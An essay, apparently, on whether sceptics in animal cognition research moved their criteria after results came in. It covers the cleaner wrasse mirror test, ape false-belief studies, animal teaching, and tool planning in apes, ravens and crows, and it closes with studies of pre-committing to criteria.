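De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, concluded that the wrasse fell short of self-recognition, mainly because the injected gel probably hurt or irritated them. Fish given the sham mark had not scraped, so the feeling alone was not enough, but a feeling combined with the sight of a spot might be. Rhesus macaques, for example, fail the test with a painted mark but use a mirror to groom around surgical implants in their heads, which they can feel as well as see. De Waal therefore put the wrasse on the level of monkeys rather than apes.

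This was a fair objection. Gallup's dye was a purely visual mark in 1970, the macaque study dates from 2010, and de Waal had already distinguished a "felt mark test" from the ordinary kind in a 2016 book.

De Waal had less reason to object that many fish scrape themselves anyway, and that the best evidence would be behaviour never seen without a mirror. Chimpanzees also touch their faces without mirrors, and they only had to touch a mark on the face to pass the mark test. De Waal could reply that chimpanzees do other things with mirrors, since he had seen them use his sunglasses to look inside their mouths while feeling their teeth. That is a good reason to be more confident about chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain why a fish that rubs a mark should fail the test when a chimpanzee that touches one passes. De Waal thought it absurd that only animals with hands, trunks or flexible necks could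 have a concept of themselves.

De Waal also objected to dividing animals into those with self-awareness and those without it. He held the gradualist view that self-awareness develops in layers and that every animal has some of it. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will carry its weight. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but they don't simply see a stranger in the mirror. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with unfamiliar monkeys, starting with the first exposure. De Waal wanted a much larger set of tests, including some that don't depend on vision. His proposal would hold every species to the same standard, but it doesn't specify how to decide which layer a given animal has reached.

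Gallup and the psychologist James Anderson replied in 2020 that only humans and some great apes had given convincing evidence of self-recognition. They suggested that the wrasse might scrape instinctively when it sees a mark on another fish, much as people yawn when others do. The posturing might be an attempt to get the other fish to show its parasite more clearly. Gallup also told National Geographic that a wrasse might scrape its throat to draw the other fish's attention to the parasite.

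They demanded repeated studies (ideally by different laboratories), a reasonable number of individuals that pass, and experiments to rule out other explanations. The table breaks down the last demand into the controls that Kohda and colleagues list.

| Demand | Use before the wrasse study | Chimpanzees' record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated studies, ideally by different laboratories | Gallup disputed a claim about tamarins, which then failed to replicate | Met |
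| A reasonable number of individuals pass | Critics discounted the elephants, of which one in three passed | About 40% of 97 |
| Moving the mirror does not revive aggression | Gallup and a colleague tried it with macaques in the 1980s | No chimpanzee test cited |
| Animals new to mirrors do not respond at once | Gallup's 1970 study | Two animals, watched for 30 minutes |
| Seeing a marked companion does not set off the response | None cited | No chimpanzee test cited |
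| The animal can see the mark but not feel it | Gallup's 1970 study | Met |

Most of these demands predated the fish study. Quanta Magazine's *A Self-Aware Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018) describes the tamarin dispute, in which Gallup challenged the work of another primate researcher, Marc Hauser. Heyes had also challenged the chimpanzee results in 1994, attributing the animals' face-touching to the anaesthetic. A team that included Gallup published a rebuttal three years later.

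Gallup and Anderson applied some of the demands too loosely. According to Kohda's team, the two gave no figure for a reasonable number of individuals, so nobody could say in advance when a species had reached it. They also required animals new to mirrors to ignore their marks, although the evidence that chimpanzees do so came from two animals in 1970. This control is sensible, but nobody had properly measured the standard by which the wrasse could fail it.

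### Six more experiments

Kohda and colleagues tried to answer the critics in 2022. New students ran the basic test on eight new fish. All eight scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and none did so with a sham mark or without the mirror. The team had already chosen throat-scraping as its measure in the 2019 paper, so the earlier doubt about how it made that choice does not apply to this result.

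Six other fish received a blue mark, then a green one, then a brown one. None scraped at blue or green, but all six scraped at brown, bringing the total for brown to 14 of 14 fish. If the team had used only blue gel, cleaner wrasse would now be listed as failing the test. Other species' failures are therefore weaker evidence than they once seemed, since nearly all of those animals had marks that meant nothing to them. The result also shows that wrasse don't scrape just because they have been injected and see a spot. It doesn't rule out Gallup's suspicion, expressed in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, that wrasse have a "hardwired preoccupation" with blemishes that look like parasites.

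To see how fish would respond to an irritating mark, the team injected gel into another six fish at a depth of about 3 millimetres, rather than the usual depth of less than 1 millimetre. These fish scraped about 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and at a similar rate with one. Fish with the shallow mark never scraped their throats without a mirror, so that mark probably doesn't itch. However, a fish might still feel it faintly and scrape only when it also sees what looks like a parasite, as de Waal had proposed.

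The strongest experiment tested Gallup's rival explanations directly. The team marked six fish that had already passed and let each see a marked neighbour through glass. If scraping were a signal to another fish, or a contagious response to its parasite, the six should have scraped, but none did in two hours. In a similar control in the 2019 study, spots on the mirror's surface produced no scraping. Gallup and Anderson's request for a marked companion seems to have had no precedent, but it was fair because the competing explanations predict different results. The result gave them much less reason to keep proposing that the wrasse were responding to another fish.

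Six mirror-trained wrasse did not become aggressive again when researchers moved their mirror, whereas two macaques that had grown used to a mirror did when it was moved to another side of their cage. The researchers concede that this is weak evidence of self-recognition, because the wrasse might have got used to one particular "other fish" and recognised it wherever it appeared.

The team marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror and hoped they would scrape their throats little or not at all. Five of them scraped within two hours. The nine averaged 0.44 scrapes an hour, compared with 2.36 for fish with mirror experience. The team admitted that people could cite the result either for or against self-recognition.

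Adding the four fish from 2019 gives 17 passes out of 18, or 94%, compared with about 40% of 97 chimpanzees. The small sample was no longer a reason to dismiss the first study. But the comparison doesn't show that wrasse recognise themselves more reliably than chimpanzees, because the mark on the wrasse looked like a parasite, while chimpanzees soon lose interest in a spot of dye. A reflex would also produce a pass rate close to 100%, and repeating the same test on more fish does little to rule one out. The fish with marked neighbours are better evidence against a reflex than the other 14 passes.

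### Photographs, and fish that had never seen a mirror

In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed that Gallup's chimpanzees had matched the movements they felt with the movements they saw, without any mental picture of themselves. Shumpei Sogawa, who works with Kohda, told Distillations that he sees this argument as moving the goalposts. That is unfair to Mitchell, who made the argument about chimpanzees more than 20 years before anyone published a mirror test of the wrasse.

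It also led to a good experiment. Photographs don't move, so an animal that recognises itself in one can't be matching movements. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), Kohda, Bshary and colleagues showed photographs to ten new fish. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked pictures of themselves about as often as pictures of strangers. All ten then passed the mark test, and the team showed them photographs again, including some that combined one fish's face with another's body.

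| Photograph shown after the mark test | Mean attacks in five minutes |
|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 1.4 |
| Own face, stranger's body | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 20.2 |

The fish evidently relied on the face. In another test, eight fish attacked the face of a familiar neighbour about nine times in five minutes but their own only 1.5 times, so they were not treating their own face as just another familiar one. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* that fish that have passed the mirror test also form a mental image of their body.

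The photographs most relevant to de Waal's objection showed the fish themselves with a brown mark on the throat. Six of eight fish scraped their own throats after seeing one, although they had no marks of their own to feel. None scraped after seeing a picture of itself without a mark or of a familiar fish with one. This is the best evidence so far that irritation doesn't explain the scraping, but it is limited, because one fish did 14 of the 22 scrapes and three fish scraped only once in an hour. Kohda and colleagues also say the eight had never been marked, yet the fish in the paper's video had carried a mark two months earlier.

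In *Self-awareness in fish?*, the psychologist Alain Morin (2023) replied that the results might come from some mechanism "no one thought about yet". No result could rule that out. His stronger argument was that a mental image of one's face would be only a tiny part of what he calls private self-awareness, and would not show that a fish can reflect on its emotions, goals or memories. He did not adopt this position to exclude fish, since he finds no conclusive evidence of private self-awareness in chimpanzees either, as Kohda and colleagues acknowledge.

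The Osaka team has also shifted its criteria. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025), Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the fastest after about 30 minutes. The team argues that associative learning could not work so quickly, so the fish must already have been self-aware. In 2022 the team had predicted that fish new to mirrors would scrape little or not at all if they needed to learn to recognise themselves, and was uneasy when five of nine scraped. Three years later, nearly the same result had become its main evidence for self-awareness. The team never said beforehand how many fish would have to scrape, or how soon, for the result to count against self-awareness. The claim about speed is also doubtful because, according to the 2023 paper, cleaner wrasse can form long-term memories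 from a single trial.

Sogawa and colleagues also renamed one of the phases. Earlier papers classed the odd movements of the first week as contingency testing, which came before self-recognition. In the 2025 paper, they place recognition in the first few hours, so they call those movements "mirror-exploring" and apply the old name to different movements that they saw earlier. This has some basis, because the movements now called contingency testing did stop before the first scrape. But the original case for the wrasse relied partly on its having gone through the same phases as apes, and that part now needs to be made again. Later, three fish picked up bits of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down while watching the reflection. Although only three fish did this, it is closer to the mirror-specific behaviour that de Waal had wanted.

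The new timings also show how little researchers know about how mirror-naive chimpanzees respond to the test. Gallup stopped watching his two after 30 minutes, about when the fastest wrasse began to scrape. The chimpanzees might have touched their marks if he had watched for two hours.

### What does a pass mean now?

Some of the resistance had softened by 2026. Morin told Distillations that wrasse may have a visual concept of themselves, but that if so, recognising oneself in a mirror is a very limited form of self-awareness. Gallup died in July 2026, and his 2020 paper with Anderson was his last major defence of the older view.

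Other researchers still treat the fish differently. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) report that one beluga passed one of a series of mark tests. They also list species for which mirror tests have given evidence of a high level of self-awareness. The list includes elephants and magpies without qualification, but the wrasse only "to some extent". This ranking makes no sense if it is based only on mark tests, since one elephant in three passed. Researchers could defend it by arguing that elephants explore their bodies more freely at a mirror, but then exploration is the criterion, and they should say so for every species.

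Evidence from humans gives good reason to infer less from a pass than Gallup did. Kohda and colleagues note that children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they pass a standard test of understanding other people's beliefs. Certain kinds of brain damage take away adults' mirror recognition but leave their understanding of other minds intact. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* suggests the more modest interpretation that passing requires an animal to be aware of its own body as a lasting object in the world. This revision is legitimate because the evidence for it doesn't depend on whether a fish passed, and because it reduces what a pass shows about chimpanzees by the same amount. It would not be legitimate to adopt the modest interpretation for wrasse but not for apes.

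Even the modest interpretation remains unsettled for the wrasse. The team's experiments have ruled out several simpler explanations, but all of its studies from 2019 to 2025 come from Osaka, so they do not satisfy Gallup and Anderson's request for results from different laboratories. That request predates the dispute about fish, and studies of chimpanzees have met it.

The Osaka team has since made much bolder claims. In 2019 they denied that passing showed self-awareness, but by 2025 they were proposing that self-awareness had existed since the early bony fishes, around 450 million years ago. They now think that many species which failed the mark test, including pigs and rhesus monkeys, probably recognise themselves. The results with blue and green marks show that the test can miss self-recognition, but if every failure can be explained that way, the test can only add species to the list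 of those that recognise themselves. A failure means more when researchers know that the animal cares about the mark. Kohda and colleagues describe an experiment close to this, in which marmosets had a dot of chocolate cream, a favourite food, put on their heads and tried to eat it off the mirror.

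## Did sceptics accept results that met criteria set beforehand?

Before the cleaner wrasse passed the mirror test, researchers had not agreed how much it would prove if a fish passed. In disputes about whether animals understand other minds, teach, and plan for the future, researchers published criteria before an animal met them, so we can check how sceptics responded and whether they had raised their objections before the results.

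### Sarah's photographs and Harman's banana

*Theory of mind* means attributing mental states, such as wants and beliefs, to oneself and others. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because assuming them helps to predict behaviour. Their subject was Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training. She watched four short videotapes of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the cage, or lay behind a box. The trainer paused the tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the person had to take heavy blocks off the box before moving it.

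Premack and Woodruff inferred that Sarah understood what the person wanted, but they admitted this experiment could not rule out other explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had often climbed on things to reach something herself. She might also have picked what she would do in the person's place. According to The Open University, several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, independently objected that she could have solved the problem for herself without thinking about the person's intentions.

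The philosophers who replied to the article also proposed a better test. Someone with a false belief acts on that belief, so a subject that considers only the facts will predict the wrong action. In Gilbert Harman's 1978 version, one chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into one of two pots. Someone then distracts the second chimpanzee and moves the banana to the other pot. Harman argued that the first chimpanzee seems to have a concept of belief if it expects the second to reach into the original pot.

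Child psychologists took up the idea. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the Sally-Anne task, in which a doll called Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A child who understands false beliefs says that Sally will look in the basket.

For many years apes failed comparable tests. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* describes several experiments in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans gave no reliable evidence of understanding false beliefs, although they did well at related tasks. For example, chimpanzees go for food that a dominant rival cannot see rather than food that the rival can see. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand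 false beliefs. Both were prominent defenders of apes' mental abilities, so sceptics were not the only ones who accepted the failures.

In 2016 a team led by Christopher Krupenye and Fumihiro Kano, which also included Call and Tomasello, reported that apes had passed a false-belief test. Bugnyar explains in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (2017) that the team used anticipatory looking, a method developed for infants who cannot yet talk. The apes watched films in which an actor dressed as an ape hid himself or an object in one of two places while a man looked on. While the man was away, the hidden target moved to the second place and then left the scene. When the man came back, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked before he acted. In one experiment, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either place looked first where the man wrongly believed his target to be. In the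 other, 20 of 30 did. If the apes had looked at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur about once in 60 experiments, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about once in ten.

This result fits Harman's criterion closely, because he had asked what the ape *expects*, and looking ahead is one way to measure expectation. Heyes objected in 2017 that colours and movements from earlier in the film might have drawn the apes' eyes to the right place. She suggested repeating the events with inanimate objects instead of people. Krupenye's team did so and got the result that Heyes had said would count against her explanation. The apes made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference for the correct place.

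Other doubts concern the method. An ape may glance at the right place without being able to use what it knows to get food, and apes had failed earlier tests in which they had to choose. Researchers have also struggled to reproduce some of the results with infants. In the 2017 helping study, apes acted differently towards a person who needed help depending on whether that person's belief was true or false, which partly answers the doubt about glances.

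### Were the apes following rules about behaviour?

An older objection applies to Harman's test itself. An ape would look at the correct pot, even with no concept of belief, if it had learned that people go back to the place they were facing when an object disappeared.

Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues developed this into a general argument. An ape cannot observe that another animal sees something. It has to infer this from cues, such as open eyes and a clear line between the eyes and the food. But an ape that detects these cues and has learned what usually follows them can already predict what the other animal will do. Inferring that the animal *sees* the food does not change the prediction, so no number of experiments of the usual kind can show that apes make the inference. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives an example of a rule that predicts behaviour from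 cues alone, that someone will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it.

Tomasello and Call replied that chimpanzees had succeeded in many kinds of experiment, and that each would need its own rule to explain it, whereas a single assumption about what chimpanzees understand explains all the results. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes one such experiment. A man sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee from a bucket, with a second bucket of food some metres away. When he stood up and turned towards the second bucket, the chimpanzee rushed there ahead of him. But if a call had just come from a walkie-talkie in that direction, the chimpanzee stayed where it was for longer, presumably because it understood that he was going to fetch the walkie-talkie. His movement was the same in both cases. A critic can still explain this with a rule (people who stand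 up after a noise go to the noise), but has to add another rule for every experiment.

Years earlier, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, had argued that a variety of evidence helps only if the mental explanation does better than its rivals in each case. She did not conclude that apes lack theory of mind, which she thought would be premature. Instead she described an experiment that could provide evidence for it, using an idea that Gallup and others had suggested, and she invited other researchers to point out its flaws. It has three stages:

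1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through one pair but not the other. From outside, only the rims distinguish them, and the chimpanzee never sees anyone else wearing either pair.
2. Two trainers stand in a room with four containers. One leaves while a third person hides food. Both then point at a container, and the chimpanzee gets a reward for following the trainer who stayed.
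3. On occasional test trials, both trainers stay and put on goggles, one the opaque pair and the other the see-through pair. Rewards on these trials do not depend on whom the chimpanzee follows, so it cannot learn the answer during the test.

A chimpanzee with a concept of seeing should follow the trainer in the see-through goggles. It can't choose between the trainers using rules about eyes and faces, because both trainers face the food with their eyes covered. It also can't have learned a rule about rim colour by watching others.

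In 2019 Kano and colleagues built a version of this test into the false-belief film. One group of apes learned up close that a panel was opaque. Another group learned that a panel that looked the same from a distance was see-through. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind such a panel while the costumed actor moved an object and then took it away. Only the apes that had learned the panel was opaque looked in anticipation at the place where the man had last seen the object. *When shapes are more than shapes* accepts this looking as a sign that the apes expected the man to act on a false belief.

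The two groups saw the same film, so no rule about the man's behaviour in it can explain why they looked at different places. A critic could still say that the apes had learned what they themselves could react to from behind the panel and expected the same of the man, but that is already close to a simple idea of seeing. In the dog study, dogs did not use their experience of new barriers to work out what a person could see. Dogs are good at learning about human behaviour, so their failure is some evidence that such learning does not easily lead to passing the test.

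Many researchers still do not fully credit animals with theory of mind. The dog study, published five years after Kano's, describes theory of mind in its "richest definition" as probably unique to humans, and warns that non-verbal tests usually cannot show whether an animal is attributing mental states or following rules about behaviour. That objection was in print long before any ape passed a false-belief test, so raising it now does not change the criteria after the fact. Heyes's design also called for measuring what animals chose rather than where they looked, and for trying the procedure on children whose understanding of minds researchers had measured in another way. A sceptic may fairly ask for either. But a sceptic who accepted the goggles design before 2019 and now rejects it in principle should give a reason that would have applied to the design then too.

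### The ants that met the definition of teaching

In the case of teaching, researchers disputed what meeting the criterion showed. They had assumed that a teacher must be sensitive to what the pupil knows and able to attribute mental states to it. Tim Caro and Marc Hauser dropped both requirements in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (1992) because they argued that natural selection could favour instruction without either. Caro had begun to work out their definition while watching cheetah mothers with their cubs on the Serengeti. It has three parts, which the National Wildlife Federation's *Do Animals Teach?* summarises. The teacher changes its behaviour in the presence of an inexperienced pupil, it puts itself at a disadvantage by doing so, and the pupil learns something faster or earlier in life than it would alone. An observer can check each part without knowing what the teacher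 intends.

In 2006 Nigel Franks and Tom Richardson reported that an ant met the definition. A *Temnothorax albipennis* worker that has found food may lead a nestmate to it, a behaviour called tandem running. The leader stops when a gap opens between them and goes on when the follower catches up and taps her with its antennae. Followers found the food in about 200 seconds on average, against about 310 for ants searching alone. Leading slows the leader down, since she could have reached the food about four times as fast on her own.

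Hoppitt (2008) considered both this and a case involving meerkats strong by Caro and Hauser's criteria. National Geographic's *Are we the teachable species?* describes how adult meerkats bring their pups dead or wounded scorpions to practise on, then livelier ones as the pups improve. The adults choose prey by the sound of the pups' begging. When researchers played recordings of older pups to a group with young ones, the adults brought more live prey. They can therefore bring prey that suits the pups' skill without knowing what the pups can do. Alex Thornton, who studied the meerkats, told Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?* that "the whole point is that meerkats teach, despite not being clever."

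Critics object that this isn't what people mean by teaching. Scientific American's *Is Pedagogy Specific to Humans?* presents the view that humans evolved a system for passing on knowledge through communication, and that no other species has anything similar. An ant learns where a particular food source is, whereas a child who is shown how to use a hammer learns something about hammers in general.

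Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different abilities. The ants teach if teaching means helping others to learn at some disadvantage to the teacher. But meeting the definition is very little evidence that they are deliberately trying to remedy another ant's ignorance, since an animal with no idea of ignorance can meet all three conditions. Caro and Hauser had said in 1992 that they were not testing for that understanding, so the objectors are neither going back on an agreement nor identifying a mistake in the definition. It would be overattribution to conclude, just because the ants met the definition, that they know what their pupils don't know.

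Other critics, including Richard Byrne and Lisa Rapaport, have argued that the definition is too strict and misses real cases. Chimpanzee mothers, for instance, help their young to use tools, but according to Discover Wildlife the evidence does not meet every condition. It would be odd to conclude from this that ants understand teaching better than chimpanzees do. *Teaching can teach us a lot* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2012) defends the definition against Byrne and Rapaport. *How to learn about teaching* (Kline, 2015) traces much of the disagreement to different fields defining the word differently.

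### Tulving's spoon

In research on planning, by contrast, critics found evidence that the criterion was too loose for the ability it was meant to detect. The psychologist Endel Tulving believed that only humans can relive their past and imagine their future, an ability called *mental time travel*. In 2005 he proposed a test of this claim, based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding one. Tulving wrote that if an animal passed an equivalent test, it would "force the rejection" of his hypothesis (quoted in Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014, *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*).

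*Apes save tools for future use* (2006) reported the following year that apes had passed the test. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a plastic pipe to get grapes out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from several objects before it left the room. An hour later, the ape could return and use whatever it had brought back. The table gives results from this study and three later ones, based on trial-by-trial records collected by Scarf and colleagues. To succeed, an animal had to choose the right tool, carry it away and bring it back.

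| Animals | Delay | Successes per animal | Succeeded on first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bonobos and 3 orangutans (2006) | 1 hour | 2 to 15 of 16 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 chimpanzees and 1 orangutan (2008) | 70 minutes | 11 or 12 of 14 | 2 of 3 |
| 10 chimpanzees (2008) | 1 hour | 0 to 7 of 17 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 long-tailed macaques (2012) | 5 minutes | 0 of 17 | 0 of 6 |

The reaction in 2006 was mixed. Thomas Suddendorf had coined the term mental time travel with Michael Corballis and shared Tulving's view that it was uniquely human. In Science News' *Mental Leap*, he called the result "the most extensive foresight yet in nonhuman primates". Povinelli was unimpressed because the apes had learned to use the pipe but had no experience with the other objects, which he said "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most did not bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through, as one would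 expect if they were learning to associate it with grapes.

Suddendorf and Corballis later published stricter criteria. An animal should succeed on a single trial with a new problem, act at a different time and place from the problem, and do this in more than one kind of task. Scarf and colleagues complained of an "ever growing number of criteria" that nobody applied to children. In one study of children, 65% of four-year-olds and 29% of three-year-olds picked the right key to take back to a locked box, and researchers credited the older group with mental time travel. By Scarf and colleagues' calculation, 7 of the 19 apes performed better than chance, so Tulving's hypothesis had to be rejected.

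However, each child had only one trial. Five of the 19 apes (26%) succeeded on their first trial, about the same rate as the three-year-olds. The comparison is rough, because an experimenter told the children they were going back to the box, and the children did not have to keep hold of the key for an hour. But the apes' best scores come from repeated trials with rewards, the conditions under which associative learning works. Suddendorf and Corballis therefore had an independent reason to ask for single trials. Scarf and colleagues also have a point, since nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen.

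Suddendorf and Corballis were less careful about failures. They cited the failure of the ten chimpanzees, in a version where the animals traded tokens for food, as evidence of "surprisingly poor" foresight. *Great apes can defer exchange* later reported that chimpanzees and orangutans could make such trades after a long delay, but noted that heavy training might explain their success. If so, differences in training might also explain why the ten chimpanzees failed.

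### Five ravens and a learning model

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath set out to meet several published criteria. They chose tool use and bartering because wild ravens do not habitually do either, so an instinct for storing food could not explain success. Five hand-raised ravens learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus or handing a token to a person. Later, with no apparatus or trading partner in sight, they had to pick the useful object from a tray.

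With a 15-minute wait, the birds chose the token in 143 of 144 selections and exchanged about 78% of those tokens. With a 17-hour wait, they chose and used the stone in 89% of trials and the token in 96%. When the tray also held a small piece of food they could eat immediately, they still took the stone or token about 73% of the time. Kabadayi and Osvath gave special weight to the first trials, in which every bird chose the right object.

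In National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017), the researcher Alex Taylor welcomed the findings as a sign that ravens may have a "general planning ability". Later that year he, Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw published a critique. One complaint about such studies was that the stone and token had brought the birds food and the other objects had not, so a raven could choose correctly just by taking the most valuable thing on the tray. Even the first trial with the token came after 35 trades.

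Povinelli had already made this objection in 2006, so raising it after a pass was less of a retreat than it looks. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on children that also supports the objection. Researchers showed children a problem and then offered them two objects of high value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. A child can therefore pass the ordinary spoon test by picking the only attractive object, a flaw that would matter whoever had passed the test.

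Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a computer model could pass too. The model, which he and colleagues had already published, stores two numbers: *v*, the value of performing an action towards some object, and *w*, the value of encountering the object at all. After each step they change as follows:

Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

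Here *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, *w*′ is its learned value, and *α* is the learning rate. Lind set *α* at 0.2, the good food at 6 and the poorer food at 2. Suppose a raven hands a token to a person and gets the good food. If the value of encountering the person starts at zero, it rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 after one trade and 2.16 after two, and is close to 6 after 35. The token then gains value because it leads to the person. By the time of the test it is worth more than the poorer food, so the bird takes it without imagining any future trade.

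Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each step of the raven and ape experiments. They reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' lower score when food was available immediately and their near-perfect score when the wait was removed. They also reproduced the ravens' advantage over the apes, which in the model came from more training. The fit was not exact, and the simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone. A simpler version without *w* could not reproduce the results of either experiment. In that version an action gains value only if a reward follows immediately, so the simulated animals never learned to pick the useful object. Lind concluded only that associative learning could not be ruled out. But Kabadayi and Osvath had defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond one's current senses, in areas where one has no predisposition. A model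 that cannot imagine anything meets that definition, so meeting it is not evidence of mental time travel.

### An experiment that both sides designed

In 2009, Suddendorf and two colleagues outlined a stricter test, in which a tool that solves one problem is useless for another. Boeckle and colleagues carried it out with New Caledonian crows. Their team, which included Suddendorf and others who had disagreed about earlier planning studies, pre-registered the experiment.

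The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a dispenser. They then practised a sequence in which a crow saw the tube for one minute, chose from five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that. In the test, the crow saw the platform or the dispenser instead. The stick had been linked with food most often during practice, so a crow that chose the object it valued most should have taken the stick.

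Only four of nine crows completed the training. In ten test trials each, they chose the correct tool 9, 7, 7 and 3 times, where guessing would have averaged 2. Three of the four scored clearly above chance, and still did when the team reanalysed the results as if only the three tools had been real options.

Suddendorf and his co-authors concluded that these crows can plan for specific future tool use. This is the clearest case here of a sceptic accepting a result that met a standard he had set beforehand. But seeing the platform might have reminded the crow of the stone, and the crow might have remembered this for five minutes without thinking about what would happen later. The team therefore suggested a control in which the crow sees the apparatus removed or destroyed. A crow that is planning should then take the piece of apple on offer instead of a tool. The team also said that the crows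 should still be tested against Suddendorf and Corballis's stricter criteria for mental time travel. Those criteria had been published a decade earlier, so Suddendorf was not adding a requirement to avoid giving the crows credit.

The response to some experiments with jays was less fair. Suddendorf had promoted the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that animals cannot act for a need they do not currently feel. A bird that has just eaten its fill of one food usually loses interest in it for a while. Yet scrub jays and Eurasian jays appeared to store food according to what they would want later, which *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* calls clear evidence against the hypothesis. Some critics replied that the jays had not shown true foresight of the human kind. But the hypothesis was about acting for a future need, so it could be wrong even if the jays lacked human foresight.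 Fairer objections would be that the results may not be repeatable or that food-storing birds have a specialised instinct. Kabadayi and Osvath tried to meet the second objection by testing ravens on tasks other than storing food.

### Can behaviour show what an animal experiences?

Tulving first defined episodic memory as knowing what happened in a past event, and where and when it happened. In the 1980s he added the conscious experience of remembering, because people can know these facts about an event they don't remember, such as their own birth. This was a good reason to change the definition, and it had nothing to do with animals.

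In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported that scrub jays remember what food they have stored, where and how long ago. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the birds don't look for stored worms that will have gone off. The jays had met the old definition of episodic memory, but researchers could not show that they met the new one. Suddendorf and Busby (2003) point out that Clayton's team cautiously wrote of "episodic-like" memory because their evidence did not cover the birds' experience.

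Collaro, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel*, argue that an animal without language cannot demonstrate that it projects its mind into the past or future. If a sceptic requires such a demonstration, even animals with the ability will fail, so failure is no evidence that an animal lacks it. Collaro and colleagues propose treating episodic memory and mental time travel as separate, and asking what behaviour mental time travel would improve, which researchers could then test in both people and animals. Logan (2014), in *Making progress in non-human mental time travel*, similarly separates planning from imagining oneself in the future. There is behavioural evidence of planning in many species, but whether animals imagine themselves in the future remains unknown.

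Evidence from rats' brains changed Corballis's mind. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, fire when a rat is in particular places. When the rat rests, they sometimes fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken, or to routes it has not. Corballis took this as possible evidence that rats imagine being elsewhere. Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* describes him as an ally of researchers he had once opposed. In *Crossing the Rubicon* (2020), he wrote that the evidence increasingly suggested that mental time travel was not unique to humans. Suddendorf, who had drawn up the criteria with him, was not persuaded. The recordings do not show what, if anything, a resting rat experiences, and neither man had said beforehand what pattern of brain activity would count.

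## Does committing to a criterion beforehand change the verdict?

The best-known evidence that the timing of a criterion matters comes from experiments on hiring a police chief. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen described male and female applicants, some streetwise and others better educated. Participants tended to prefer men, and they changed their views of what the job required. For instance, they considered education more important when a man had it than when he lacked it. They did not rate a man as tougher or better qualified than a woman described in the same words. In a further experiment, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and among them the preference for men disappeared.

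These experiments were small, and Uhlmann later helped rerun some of them. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues combined materials from the first 2005 experiment and a 2007 follow-up and used a much larger sample. This time the male participants slightly favoured women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the female participants had no consistent preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women, the reverse of the original result. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

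The rerun casts doubt on the preference for men that commitment was supposed to remove, and if there is no such preference, commitment has nothing to correct. But the rerun did not include the commitment experiment, so it isn't evidence that commitment fails. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of that experiment, so the 2005 result is a weak basis for any general claim.

### Better evidence than the police chief

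A later experiment tested commitment on something closer to a scientific dispute. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, asked people to evaluate studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. Some studies assigned children to groups at random, and others matched them statistically. People who already knew the results tended to reject the method that contradicted their beliefs. Those who had to say which method was more valid before they saw the results showed no such tendency, and they also changed their minds about child care more.

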